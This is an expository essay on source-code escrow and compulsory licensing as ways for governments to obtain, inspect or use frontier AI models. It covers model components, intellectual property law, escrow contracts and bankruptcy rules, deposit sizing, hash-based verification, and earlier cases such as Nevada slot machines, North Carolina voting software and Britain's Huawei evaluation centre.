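# Source-code escrow and compulsory licensing as means of government access to advanced AI systems

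## What an AI system consists of and what the two tools would do

Source-code escrow and compulsory licensing are two legal ways for a government, or someone it chooses, to gain access to technology that a private owner would otherwise keep to itself. In escrow, the owner gives material to a custodian, who releases it only if an event specified by agreement or by law occurs. Under a compulsory licence, the law lets someone use protected technology without the owner's consent, normally for payment. Both are older than modern AI. Software buyers have long used escrow to protect themselves against a supplier's bankruptcy, and many countries have compulsory licences in their patent and copyright law.

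Interest in applying escrow and compulsory licensing to AI follows from how the leading companies do business. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) describes how American developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) have traditionally kept the core of the model private, run it on their own servers and sold access through an application programming interface, or API. An API lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. A government that buys this kind of access gets the same black-box access as any other customer, meaning that it sees the inputs and outputs but nothing in between.

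### The parts of an AI system

A large AI model turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic operations. The model weights are the numbers used in that arithmetic, often many billions of them. A training program sets the weights, starting from random values. It runs the model on large amounts of data, measures how far each output is from the target, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. The source code is the set of human-readable programs that prepare the data, train the model, run it for users and monitor it.

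*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on what "open" AI should mean, divides a model into datasets, code and weights, and subdivides each. The weights include base weights from the first, broad round of training, checkpoints saved during training, weights adapted to particular tasks, and compressed copies. An order to hand over "the weights" would have to specify which versions it covers. The choice matters because base weights predate much of the training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests.

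*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a study of the risks of publishing AI components, includes a guide to what someone can do with each component. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for judging how complete a published model is, adds training logs to these components.

| Part | What it reveals | What a holder can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Very little to a human reader | Alone, nothing; with the code for the model's architecture, run the model or retrain it for new purposes at very low computing cost |
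| Training code | The architecture, the training method, the settings | Learn how to train similar models; repeat the training, given the data and enough computing power |
| Training data | What the model learned from, including any private or copyrighted material | Study it; train a model, given the code |
| Serving software | How the developer runs the model efficiently and builds it into products | Run the model, given the weights and architecture |
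| Safety filters | How the developer tried to prevent misuse | Study the defences, or look for ways around them |
| Documentation and logs | Training choices, test methods, instructions to the people who rated the model's answers | Check the developer's account; copy its methods |

The weights plus a fairly small amount of code make a working model. Most of the other components are useful for explaining that model or building the next one. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights from theft, states that a competitor who obtains the weights can reuse, retrain or sell the model at negligible marginal cost. Running a model takes very little computing compared with training it, but a frontier model still needs a rack or more of specialised chips to run at useful speed.

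The component guide also lists tacit knowledge, the know-how of particular engineers, which is often very helpful and sometimes necessary for training advanced models. Developers cannot hand this knowledge over as files. A government holding every file could therefore probably run the current model, but it is much less clear whether it could train the next one.

### Why "source code" fits AI poorly

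Laws that mention source code were mostly written for ordinary software. If a bank's programmers write a lending program by hand, an inspector can read the code and find the line that turns an applicant down. If the bank uses a trained model instead, the code describes how training produced the model's weights, which are numbers, and how to calculate with them. The reason for the refusal lies in the weights, where no one can simply read it. The same architecture code could be used for a model that writes poetry and a model that finds flaws in banking software.

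The legal meaning of "source code" is unclear even for conventional software. Jones, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy*, examined trade agreements that restrict governments from demanding source code and found that the treaties leave the term undefined. Computer scientists told them that computer science has no settled definition either. A tribunal might reasonably read the term to include algorithms, training data and datasets, or even APIs. A footnote in the agreement between Britain and Ukraine extends it to an algorithm embedded in source code, but not to the same algorithm written in prose. It is unclear whether the term covers a model's weights, which can be a file of several hundred billion numbers.

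The UK Supreme Court held in *Emotional Perception AI Limited (Appellant) v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026) that a neural network, including its weights, is a set of instructions for manipulating data and therefore a "program for a computer" in patent law. The ruling supports the argument that a statute about programs covers weights, but it is less helpful if the statute refers to source code, which normally means the version of a program that people can read. Legislators who want a statute to cover weights would therefore do better to name them in the text.

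### Copyright, patents and trade secrets

Different intellectual property rights cover different parts of an AI system. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, lists copyright as the protection for code, patents for eligible systems and methods, and trade secrecy for weights, datasets and prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model).

Copyright stops others from copying original human expression. It covers source code and documentation, but not the underlying method. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats the status of model weights as an open question. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that weights probably don't qualify for copyright under US law, because an automated process produces them without a human author. Even if they had an author, they are functional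 objects of a kind that copyright excludes. A developer might claim the weights as a database of its own training material, but the paper finds that claim tenuous too. Meta's experience, as the paper describes it, is consistent with this view. Meta sent takedown requests to unofficial sites hosting its Llama model, then gave up as copies spread and recipients began to contest the requests.

The Beijing Intellectual Property Court reached a similar result in March 2025. It protected an image-transformation model belonging to Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, under unfair-competition law but declined to protect it under copyright, according to the National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025). The ruling concerns a single model and does not bind American or European courts.

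Whether weights contain copies of other people's works is a separate dispute. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) finds that the US Copyright Act gives no clear answer. For weights to contain a copy, the work must at least be fixed in them, meaning that someone can reliably reproduce it from them. If some weights contain copies of novels or news articles, a government that duplicated those weights might face claims from the novelists and newspapers, whatever it had arranged with the developer.

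A patent gives an inventor the right, for a limited time, to stop others from making or using an invention, in exchange for publishing how it works. In AI it would typically cover a technique for training or applying a model. The UK Supreme Court's ruling made such patents easier to seek, because a claim that involves any physical hardware now counts as an "invention", a hurdle the court called very low. The application in the case, for a system that recommends music and other media files, went back to the patent office for the remaining tests and has not yet been granted. Skadden's *Whose AI Is It Anyway?* (2026), a law firm's review, suggests that the broader scope in Britain and the EU may be leading some companies to choose patents over secrecy.

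Trade secret law protects commercially valuable information, without registration or publication, for as long as the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It does not protect against a rival who discovers the same thing independently. *Developing and protecting AI systems*, a guide from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, describes trade secret protection as particularly effective where only a system's outputs leave the organisation. That description fits a frontier model behind an API fairly well. US policy also encourages reliance on trade secrets. The National Law Review's *Can You Keep (an AI) Secret?* (2026) attributes their growing role partly to decisions by the US patent and copyright offices that limit protection for AI-generated material.

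The most valuable part of the system is therefore protected mainly by trade secrecy, which seems the weakest of the available rights and lasts only as long as nobody leaks the file. Under escrow, a leak from the custodian could end that legal protection as well as expose the file. A compulsory licence would give permission to use the file but would not by itself provide a copy.

### Inspecting, holding, using and owning

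In an escrow arrangement, a custodian holds deposited material and releases it to a beneficiary if a specified condition is met. In ordinary commercial escrow, if a software supplier goes bankrupt, the custodian gives the source code to a company that relies on the software, so that the company can keep it running. A public version could name a government agency as beneficiary or custodian and set a serious accident or a court order as the release condition. The beneficiary would have no access to the material until that condition was met, but would be assured of receiving it then.

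The most familiar compulsory licence is in American music. A singer who records someone else's song pays the songwriter a rate set by a public body, the Copyright Royalty Board. Plagiarism Today's *Is Compulsory Licensing for AI the Future?* explains that the songwriter cannot refuse. Patent law has a version for the state, called government use, which lets an agency or its contractor use an invention without asking first. The owner can then only claim payment.

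Debates about "access" to AI tend to run together four different things that a state may want.

- **To inspect.** Officials examine the system and go home. In June 2026 the US government reportedly asked Meta to share its models for review, according to Moon (2026), in *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*. Inspection can go well beyond black-box testing. Jones and colleagues distinguish white-box access, to the weights and internal computations, from "outside-the-box" access, to code, data, documentation and the developer's own test results. None of these requires the inspector to leave with a copy.
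- **To hold a copy.** The state, or a custodian acting for it, keeps the files somewhere the developer cannot delete or change them. It may never open them.
- **To use.** An agency runs the model for its own purposes, such as defending government networks. It needs the legal right to do so and also a working copy or time on the developer's servers.
- **To own.** The state takes over the rights themselves, including the right to shut the developer out.

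Escrow supplies a copy of the system, which a government can inspect or use if the release terms allow it. A compulsory licence grants only the right to use the system, so the government would still need to obtain a copy. Neither tool transfers ownership, so a government that wanted it would have to buy the company's assets or expropriate them.

### Two other things people call a licence

In American debate during 2026, "licensing" AI has mostly meant release approval, in which a developer needs government permission before publishing or selling a model. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a voluntary scheme for early government access and expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models,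 Mythos and Fable, which ended public access to them. On June 26, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration reportedly cleared a broad release in July.

The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that these steps amount to a licensing regime without a statute. The think tank is a committed critic of the administration, and its claim that OpenAI acted under an implied threat is an inference, though OpenAI confirmed the request in its own announcement. The rules were still unpublished in October, as Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions*. Even a strict approval regime only lets the government refuse approval. It need not give the government any code or weights, and it gives nobody a right to use the developer's technology.

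India's proposal of December 2025 causes a different confusion, because it is a compulsory licence. However, it would give AI developers access to copyrighted works, not give government access to AI systems. A working paper from the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade would let developers train on all copyrighted works that they had lawfully accessed, with no opt-out for the owners. Developers would pay a share of revenue to a central body, and authors would have to register their works to collect, according to Open Future's *India proposes "One Nation One License One Payment"* (2025). The committee behind the proposal had rejected both a free exception for AI training and voluntary licensing, according to the European Commission's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025).

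Under this scheme, the developer receives the licence, and writers and musicians cannot refuse to grant it. The scheme would not give the government access to anything inside an AI company. It has also stalled. The Hindustan Times reported in *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) that a second paper, due by February 2026, had still not appeared in October.

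### What governments would want access for

Safety oversight is mainly a reason to inspect a system. Jones and colleagues argue that the more an outside auditor can see, the more thorough the audit. Escrow could also preserve the exact version that inspectors tested, or the one that was running when an accident happened, which a visit cannot do. A compulsory licence would help little here unless a developer tried to use its intellectual property rights to block the testing.

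For national defence, a government may want information about a model or want to use it, and these require different powers. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since repealed, relied on the Defense Production Act, a law for steering industry in the interest of national security. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the order made developers report who possessed the weights of certain powerful models and how they protected those weights. It did not make developers hand the weights over. A military that wanted to run a model over its maker's objection would need a power closer to government use, and a copy of the model.

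Escrow is traditionally used to protect continuity of service. If a hospital system or a tax office depends on a model and the developer fails, a deposit could keep the service going, provided the agency also has the right to run the model, the chips to run it on and staff who understand it.

Compulsory licensing is best suited to promoting competition, since it lets rivals use what one firm controls. *Against the Open Source / Closed Source Dichotomy*, an online essay, proposes a narrower version in which developers share code and knowledge only with organisations that meet a regulator's standards. The essay suggests that sharing could weaken the incentive to race, because no firm could keep the whole gain from getting ahead. That would worry the firms that pay for training, because a rival with the weights could offer the same model without paying to create it. The licence fee would therefore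 matter a great deal.

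## How a source-code escrow works, and what it would take for an AI model

A company that buys software usually receives only the form that a computer can run, so it cannot repair or update the program without the supplier. Escrow is the usual compromise. Raymond, in *Software Licenses, Source Code Escrows, and Trustee Powers* (2007), says suppliers agree to it reluctantly because they might otherwise lose the sale, especially when a small developer is selling to a large firm. Customers also value the leverage escrow gives them in disputes over support.

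Governments already use escrow as customers. VITA's *Source code escrow*, part of Virginia's procurement manual, leaves the state agency and the supplier to negotiate the release conditions. The conditions it suggests include a very broad one, failure to perform any obligation under the agreement.

### The contract, the deposit and the tests

The depositor (the supplier), the beneficiary (the customer) and the custodian all sign an escrow contract. The *SaaS Escrow Single Beneficiary Agreement Template* (2021), published by the commercial custodian Escrow London, is a complete contract for software that runs on the supplier's servers. It is a useful guide here because a frontier model offered through an API also runs on the supplier's servers.

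The supplier has twenty business days to deliver a full copy of the source code, along with the system images and documentation needed to build the product. It also delivers the passwords and keys to its cloud accounts, so the customer could take over the running service without rebuilding it. A form lists the hardware and outside software the product needs and the people who know how it works. The supplier must make a new deposit after each release and send the new passwords whenever they change.

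A deposit can appear complete and still be unusable. Ezel's *Source Code Escrow Agreement*, a template for use in New York, sets out three levels of verification. An inventory compares the files with a list of what should be there. In a technical review, an expert judges whether the material is complete. In a full build, the expert compiles the program in a clean environment, which exposes any dependence on something that exists only on the supplier's machines. A program can compile and still not work, so the most thorough check is to run it. Escode's *Software escrow clause*, from another commercial custodian, describes verification as establishing that the code is complete, functional and executable.

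Escrow London bills these tests to whichever party requests them, unless the deposit proves incomplete, in which case the supplier pays and has thirty days to replace it. Overly and Karlyn's checklist for practitioners, *Source Code Escrow Agreements*, also advises customers to make the supplier pay if verification fails. A customer that skips the tests may not discover that a deposit is defective until it needs the code. Even after testing a deposit, Escrow London does not warrant that it is usable, and it accepts no responsibility for the accuracy of what the supplier sends.

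### Release, objection and the licence

Under Escrow London's terms, the customer can claim the deposit if the supplier seriously fails to support the product, enters insolvency proceedings, stops trading, or sells its rights to a buyer who won't offer similar protection at a similar price. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, insolvency and neglected maintenance are also release conditions in the standard agreements of NCC, a British custodian.

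Release can take six weeks even when nobody contests it. A customer whose supplier has stopped providing support must first give it written notice and ten business days to fix the problem. The customer then sends the custodian a statutory or notarised declaration of the facts, which the custodian forwards to the supplier. The supplier has ten business days to object. If it doesn't, the custodian has ten more to hand over the material.

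If the supplier objects, the custodian keeps the deposit until the two sides agree or an arbitrator decides. The arbitrator works from written documents, without a hearing, and decides only whether a release condition existed when the supplier objected. The loser pays the arbitrator's fees. The contract sets no deadline for the decision.

The customer also needs permission to use what it receives, so the contract includes a licence that takes effect on release. The licence is irrevocable and royalty-free, and the customer can extend it to contractors. However, the customer may use the material only to continue the service it was already buying, and must keep it confidential. Escode's *Release conditions management* points out that the customer still has to read, rebuild and redeploy the application after release.

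### What American bankruptcy law protects

Customers most obviously want escrow to cover bankruptcy, but that is when a contract is least reliable. A bankruptcy trustee, who manages the failed company's property for its creditors, may reject contracts that both sides are still performing. In *Lubrizol* (1985), a federal appeals court applied this power to a technology licence. Raymond explains that, under this ruling, a licensee could lose the use of the technology and have only a claim for money against a bankrupt company.

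Congress responded in 1988 with section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code. According to the US Senate committee's report, the section was meant to make clear that rejection could not unilaterally cut off a licensee's right to use intellectual property. If the trustee rejects a licence, the licensee can treat the contract as over and claim damages, provided the rejection is a serious enough breach. Alternatively, it can keep its rights to the intellectual property as they stood just before the bankruptcy, for the rest of the contract and any extension it is entitled to. A licensee that keeps its rights must go on paying royalties and give up certain claims against the estate, and it cannot make the trustee supply maintenance or new versions.

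The protection extends to "any agreement supplementary to" the licence. Cooley's *Protecting IP Rights From A Licensor's Bankruptcy* (2009), a law firm's guide, reads this phrase as covering technology escrow, which is why Escrow London calls its contract supplementary. If the licensee asks in writing, the trustee must hand over the protected material to the extent that the contracts provide, and must not interfere with the licensee's right to get it from someone else, such as a custodian.

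Section 365(n) should cover secret model weights even if copyright does not, because the Bankruptcy Code counts trade secrets as intellectual property. But under the Senate report, as Raymond quotes it, the parties must have agreed on access before the bankruptcy filing, and the material must have physically existed on the filing day. A customer could therefore claim the model already in escrow, but not one the company finished training a month after it filed.

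The release condition may also be unenforceable. Section 365(e) disables contract terms that change the parties' rights solely because one of them is insolvent or has filed for bankruptcy. Raymond found no clear answer, as of 2007, to whether section 365(n) preserves an escrow that releases the code on bankruptcy alone. He advises tying release to the trustee's rejection of the licence or to a serious breach, such as a failure to provide support. Escrow London's contract includes bankruptcy triggers that may be unenforceable, but it also allows release for failure to support the product, which is a safer ground for a customer to rely on.

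A regulator would have a more basic difficulty, because Section 365(n) protects licensees and an agency that has never taken a licence to the model has no rights to retain. A public escrow scheme would therefore need its own bankruptcy rule. Congress could write one, but the federal Bankruptcy Code would override any state law that conflicted with it.

### Replacing the parties with public bodies

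Suppose a public body is the custodian, a regulator is the beneficiary, and a statute sets the release conditions. The paperwork could stay much the same, but the parties would have quite different reasons to cooperate.

A commercial custodian is trusted because it has no use for the code, but its terms are rather weak for something as valuable as a frontier model. Escrow London limits its liability to the annual fee, can withdraw on sixty days' notice, and may delete the material if the supplier doesn't collect it within sixty days of termination. A public custodian could keep a deposit for as long as the law required, and no client could end the arrangement by not paying. But it would belong to the same state as the agency that wants the deposit opened. Public bodies have held private code before, but developers would reasonably ask what would happen if a minister pressed the custodian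 to release the deposit. A separate budget, fixed terms for the custodian's head and an access log that the developer can read would help.

Making a regulator the beneficiary changes the developer's incentives. An ordinary customer and its supplier both want a working product, and a good deposit helps the supplier win the contract. A regulator, however, might open the deposit to build a case against the developer, which would then have reason to supply the least that passes inspection. Verification would therefore have to be mandatory, and the developer should not choose the tests. The developer would still have one incentive to make a good deposit, because it could use the deposit to show what it had really deployed if it were wrongly accused of running a dangerous version.

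The licence would also need rewriting, because an investigator may want to alter a copy of the model to see how it behaves, and permission to continue a service would not cover that. But a statute that let the regulator "use" the deposit without limiting the purpose might allow the government to run the model for its own work, which would be closer to a compulsory licence than to oversight.

A statute can bind developers who would never sign a contract. Its release conditions could include an accident, a court order, or a company's refusal to let inspectors in. The hard choice is how to handle objections to release. Escrow London's procedure, in which an objection freezes release indefinitely, would be close to useless while a faulty model was still running. But if developers had no right to object, the deposit would be little more than a delayed government copy. A workable compromise would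 have a judge rule within days while the custodian keeps the material intact and unopened. Even then, the legislature could widen the release conditions after developers had handed everything over, and no custodian can promise that it won't.

### A deposit for a model with a trillion weights

The weights of a trillion-weight model, stored at two bytes each, take up 2 terabytes, which fits on a single large disk. The rest of the deposit depends on what the regulator wants to be able to do.

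A checkpoint from which training can resume is much larger than the finished model because it includes running records that the training program keeps for each weight. With Adam, a common training method, these records typically add about 12 bytes per weight, bringing each checkpoint to 14 terabytes. The training data is assumed to be 20 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) at roughly four bytes each, with no images or video.

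| Item | Size | When to renew it | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights as served to users | 2 TB | At every change | The model itself |
| Base weights | 2 TB | With each new base model | A way to see what later training changed |
| Ten resumable checkpoints | 140 TB | During training | The ability to retrace or continue training |
| Training text | 80 TB | With each training run | The ability to repeat training or trace a behaviour to its source |
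| Code and software environment | Under 1 TB | At every release | The means to run the weights |
| Prompts, filters and tool settings | Under 1 TB | Daily | The behaviour that users actually saw |

The total is about 225 terabytes, nearly all of it checkpoints and data. A 10-gigabit connection would carry the served weights in under half an hour and the whole deposit in about two days. Storage is cheap. *Proof of retention*, an online post about preserving old models, estimates that storing a multi-terabyte bundle of the files needed to run a model costs a few hundred dollars a year. At that rate, the full deposit would cost tens of thousands of dollars a year to store, excluding security.

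Running the model takes more equipment. The weights alone fill seven chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each. A server with eight such chips has about 2,300 gigabytes, which leaves some 300 for the working memory that the model needs during each conversation. One server is enough for testing, but replacing the service for a large agency would take many. The chips must also be of the right kind, since developers tune their serving software to particular hardware. A custodian could rent the machines when it needed them, but it would then have to load the secret weights into somebody else's data centre.

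The usual verification levels have to be adapted for an AI model. An inventory works as before, but a literal "full build" would mean training the model again, which could cost about as much as the first time. A more realistic test is to load the deposited weights on a clean machine, send the model a fixed set of prompts and compare its answers with those of the live service. Because a model's output is often partly random and different chips round numbers slightly differently, testers would compare patterns over many answers instead of expecting identical text. Any such test requires decrypting the weights on the custodian's equipment, which makes theft easier than if the deposit stayed sealed, but without a test nobody would know whether the deposit works.

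Small omissions can ruin a deposit. Without the tokenizer, the file that turns text into the numbers a model takes as input, the weights are practically useless. Commercial AI products also often rely on a separate safety filter, a search index, or a router that sends easy questions to a cheaper model. A deposit of only the main model's weights could pass every test of the weights and still fail to reproduce an answer that caused an accident.

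### Showing that the deposited and deployed models match

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing even one of the trillion weights gives a completely different result, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. The developer would calculate the hash before depositing the file, and the custodian would recalculate it on receiving the file. If the computers serving the public reported the same hash when they loaded the model, the deposited and deployed files would be identical.

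It is difficult to get a reliable report from those computers. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust to supply training data, would have the trust give the hash of the approved weights to the developer's cloud provider, which would check it when the developer set up the service. This depends on the provider being trustworthy and independent, and the proposal concedes that the method fails if the developer runs the model on its own hardware. Some of the largest developers do this.

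The hardware might produce the evidence. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes loading the model and its surrounding software into secure enclaves, sealed areas of a computer that can attest to what they are running. A user could then confirm that the system answering is the one evaluators tested. The paper also cites early work using zero-knowledge proofs, which mathematically prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) presents a system, demonstrated on AI agents, that runs AI workloads in such enclaves and gives regulators tamper-resistant records while hiding the weights from them.

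A mismatch can be innocent, because developers often compress a model before serving it. At one byte per weight, the trillion-weight model becomes a 1-terabyte file with a different hash. The deposit must therefore include either the exact file used to serve users or a conversion program that produces the same bytes every time. A hash of the weights also does not cover the prompts and filters, so a better method is to hash every file in the serving system, list the hashes, and then hash the list.

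A matching hash also doesn't show that the file is useful. *Proof of retention* points out that a company could register a file full of zeros and keep it, so someone has to test the original. Once testing shows that the deposit contains a working model, the custodian can use the hash to track that model without repeating the test every week.

### How a deposit goes stale

Escode suggests monthly or quarterly deposits for ordinary software. If an AI developer changed its weights every two weeks, quarterly deposits would capture only one version in six or seven. Keeping every version would add 26 copies a year, or 52 terabytes, which is affordable. The sensible rule is to require a deposit of the weights before each change goes live, and daily copies of the prompts and settings, because these can change without any new training.

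Commercial customers mainly want the latest version. Codekeeper's *What the Fable 5 shutdown teaches every business that runs on AI* argues that a six-month-old snapshot will not rebuild today's system. Codekeeper has an interest in this claim because it sells daily backups, but the claim is sound. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) likewise says frontier models lose their value within months, as newer ones appear. An accident investigator, however, may need last spring's version, so a public custodian would have to keep old deposits when adding new ones.

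Escrow London's contract requires the supplier to update the deposit, but makes nobody responsible for noticing a missed update. A regulator could catch missed updates by requiring serving computers to report hashes of the models they run, then checking that each hash matches a deposit. Without such a check, a developer could stay formally in escrow for years with an obsolete model on deposit.

### What custodians sell today

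Several custodians now advertise escrow for AI. Escode's *What is software escrow* defines it as securing the weights, training schemas and hyperparameters (the settings chosen for training) required to rebuild a system. Codekeeper's *AI escrow* offers to copy models, prompts and workflows daily and to check monthly that the agreed parts are present. On a higher tier, Codekeeper's AI agents rebuild the system when the customer chooses. The usual conditions trigger release: insolvency, discontinued support and material breach. A South African vendor's list of what escrow should cover, in ITWeb's *Is escrow necessary or relevant to AI?*, adds datasets, access credentials and continuing vendor support.

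These sales descriptions show what a custodian is willing to store, not what a supplier has promised to deliver. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow* acknowledges that standard agreements don't typically address weights, training data or prompt libraries. Escrow London's 2021 contract, for example, never mentions weights, although they could probably count as "other materials" required to build the product. The supplier must also have written consent from the owners of any third-party code in the deposit, and all necessary consents for personal data. A developer that trained its model on text from the web could hardly give those assurances about the training data.

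The contract also assumes that the cloud accounts can pass to a single customer. A frontier developer serves many customers from shared systems, and giving one of them the passwords would expose all the others.

Codekeeper's pitch drew on the June export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, which kept the model offline for nineteen days, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026). Escrow would probably have helped Fable's users less than Codekeeper implied. A business that uses a model through an API has no weights to deposit. It can back up its own prompts and workflows, which would help it move to another model, but only Anthropic could have deposited Fable. Even if it had, the government's order might have blocked the model's release from escrow. Escrow London's contract requires the parties to comply with export law and relieves the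 custodian of any duty that a law makes unlawful.

### Proposals for escrow with a public body

Few proposals explicitly call for putting AI code or weights in escrow with a public body. The closest is "model locking", which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes from Petrie and colleagues (2024). Special chips would encrypt the weights during training. The developer could train and test the model, but could not deploy it or move it elsewhere until an oversight body supplied the decryption key. That body might be a national regulator, a treaty organisation or a group of safety evaluators.

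Model locking is an escrow of the key, and it works mainly as release approval enforced by hardware. The developer has to wait for approval, whereas in ordinary escrow it keeps using its product while the beneficiary waits for something to go wrong. The oversight body doesn't automatically receive the encrypted file, so it may hold a key to a file it doesn't have. Locking also doesn't restrain the training of dangerous models, so the proposal pairs it with other measures, such as caps on training computation. A single body with every key would have great power over the industry, though splitting each key among several holders could reduce that power.

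*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* comes closer to a true deposit. It considers letting the data trust hold an encrypted copy of the final weights, so that the trust can check a model running on the developer's own machines. According to the paper, the trust could do little to verify the deployed model if only the developer had those weights. That is a fairly strong argument for a deposit, though for the narrow purpose of confirming that the developer trained only on approved data.

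*Proof of retention* argues against making a deposit. The developer would keep the weights and regularly publish a mathematical proof that it still had the registered file. Each proof would have to answer new questions about the file's contents, because a company could save a plain hash, which is only 64 characters, and delete the model. The post calls this "strictly safer than escrow", since it creates no new copies. It is safer against theft, but it gives a regulator no access if the developer refuses, and it stops working if the developer disappears. The same limit applies to Anthropic's November 2025 promise, cited in the post, to preserve the weights of its released models for at least the company's lifetime.

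Schneier on Security proposes that the United States nationalise the leading AI companies if the markets abandon them, and run them as national laboratories. This would go well beyond escrow, because it could keep the staff, the computers and the model together. An escrow deposit would save the files, but the engineers could take other jobs and the creditors could sell the chips.

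## Earlier cases of public bodies holding or inspecting private code

Public bodies have demanded private code in other industries for decades, usually because a program made decisions that outsiders could not check. A gambler cannot tell whether a slot machine is fair, and a voter cannot watch a computer count ballots. Few of these arrangements were escrow in the strict sense, since in most of them the state mainly wanted to read the code, and keeping a copy was secondary. They are still the best available evidence of how such access works in practice.

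### Slot machines in Nevada

A manufacturer that wants to sell a new slot machine in Nevada must first get approval from the state's gaming regulators. The company submits the machine, all its software, and the source code for any program that has no use outside a gaming device. The regulators, or a private laboratory registered with them, check the software against fixed standards. For example, the machine must be designed to return at least 75 percent of the money staked, and its choice of symbols must pass statistical tests of randomness.

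Approval covers a particular version of the software, and the manufacturer needs new approval to change it. Inspectors can visit a casino, calculate a signature from the program inside a machine and compare it with the signature of the approved version. A custodian could use hashes to check model weights in the same way. Regulators have good reason to check, since in 1989 Nevada's regulators found that American Coin, a slot-machine company, had programmed video poker machines to avoid dealing the best-paying hands.

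Manufacturers comply with this system, which is still in use, because they cannot sell without approval and because gambling regulators elsewhere ask for much the same.

The best-known failure of Nevada's review of gambling software came from inside the regulator. Ronald Harris, a programmer at the Nevada Gaming Control Board, used his access to source code in the early 1990s to rig slot machines. He also worked out how to predict the numbers in electronic keno, a lottery-like game. Investigators caught him in 1995, after an accomplice tried to collect a $100,000 keno prize in Atlantic City. The keno machine was running its approved software, so checking the software's signature against the approved version would not have exposed the fraud.

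### Voting machines in North Carolina

North Carolina passed a law requiring escrow of voting machine software after more than 4,000 votes were lost, according to Carlson (2005), *North Carolina Certifies Voting Machine Vendors*. Vendors had to place in escrow all software "relevant to functionality, setup, configuration, and operation of the voting system" and, according to DWW's *US states pulling out all stops to test voting machines*, list every programmer who had worked on it. A violation was a felony and could bring a civil fine of up to $100,000. The state Board of Elections and the chairs of the state's political parties could review the code for security flaws, so rival parties could check both the vendor and the officials.

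Diebold, then a leading maker of voting machines, sued the board in November 2005, arguing that it could not comply because its machines used software such as Microsoft Windows, whose source code it did not have. It won a temporary order shielding it from liability. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, then joined the case to oppose Diebold. EFF's *E-Voting Company Forced to Comply with Election Transparency Laws* reports that the judge told Diebold it must follow the law if it wanted to keep bidding, and would face liability if it failed to. The judge also declined to interpret the law in a way that would have eased the company's worries. "We need to comply with the literal language and the statute," he said, according to a report kept by VotersUnite, an election-reform site.

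That same week the elections board certified Diebold anyway, along with Election Systems & Software (ES&S). A third vendor, Sequoia, got conditional approval. EFF sued the board, alleging that it had certified the machines before carrying out the code reviews that the law required. Diebold then withdrew from the state. Sequoia also left, after failing to persuade the board to keep it under consideration while it sought federal certification. Computerwoche's *Vendor pulls e-voting systems from certification in US state* reported that only ES&S remained.

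ES&S may have been no better able to comply than Diebold. Diebold's spokesman said the state had determined that none of the vendors could, according to Computerwoche's *EFF files suit over e-voting in N.C*. ES&S said that it regularly complied with escrow requirements in other parts of the country. The most likely explanation is that the North Carolina law, read literally, was broader than the escrow rules vendors were used to, and that the companies differed in how much legal risk they would accept. Nevada avoids the problem by asking only for source code written for gambling. A similar limit in the North Carolina law might have kept the state's market more competitive, but it would have left the operating system unexamined.

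California's 2007 review of voting systems shows more about what reviewers can find in source code than North Carolina's dispute, which was about what vendors could deliver. California's secretary of state, Debra Bowen, commissioned University of California researchers to examine systems from Diebold, Sequoia and Hart InterCivic, with access to their source code. Within weeks, the researchers found serious security flaws in all three. Bowen withdrew approval for the systems and then restored it with conditions on how counties could use them, which changed how people voted.

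### Huawei's code in Britain

The most thorough case was Britain's inspection of products from Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. British phone companies had bought a lot of Huawei equipment, and the government worried about depending on a Chinese supplier for critical networks. In November 2010 the government and Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, for specialists to examine the company's products and source code.

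Oddly, Huawei owned and funded the centre that was inspecting it. Several controls were meant to make up for this. Permanent staff needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, led the government's dealings with the centre and approved its programme of work. From 2014 an oversight board, chaired by the NCSC's chief executive with a Huawei executive as deputy, reported annually to the prime minister's national security adviser. Each year Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters.

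The government and Huawei both had to be satisfied that the centre's premises were secure. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) reported that government security teams had judged the new premises secure enough, and that Huawei's headquarters had accredited them to hold all of its source code. The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018. One recruit had failed vetting and left during probation.

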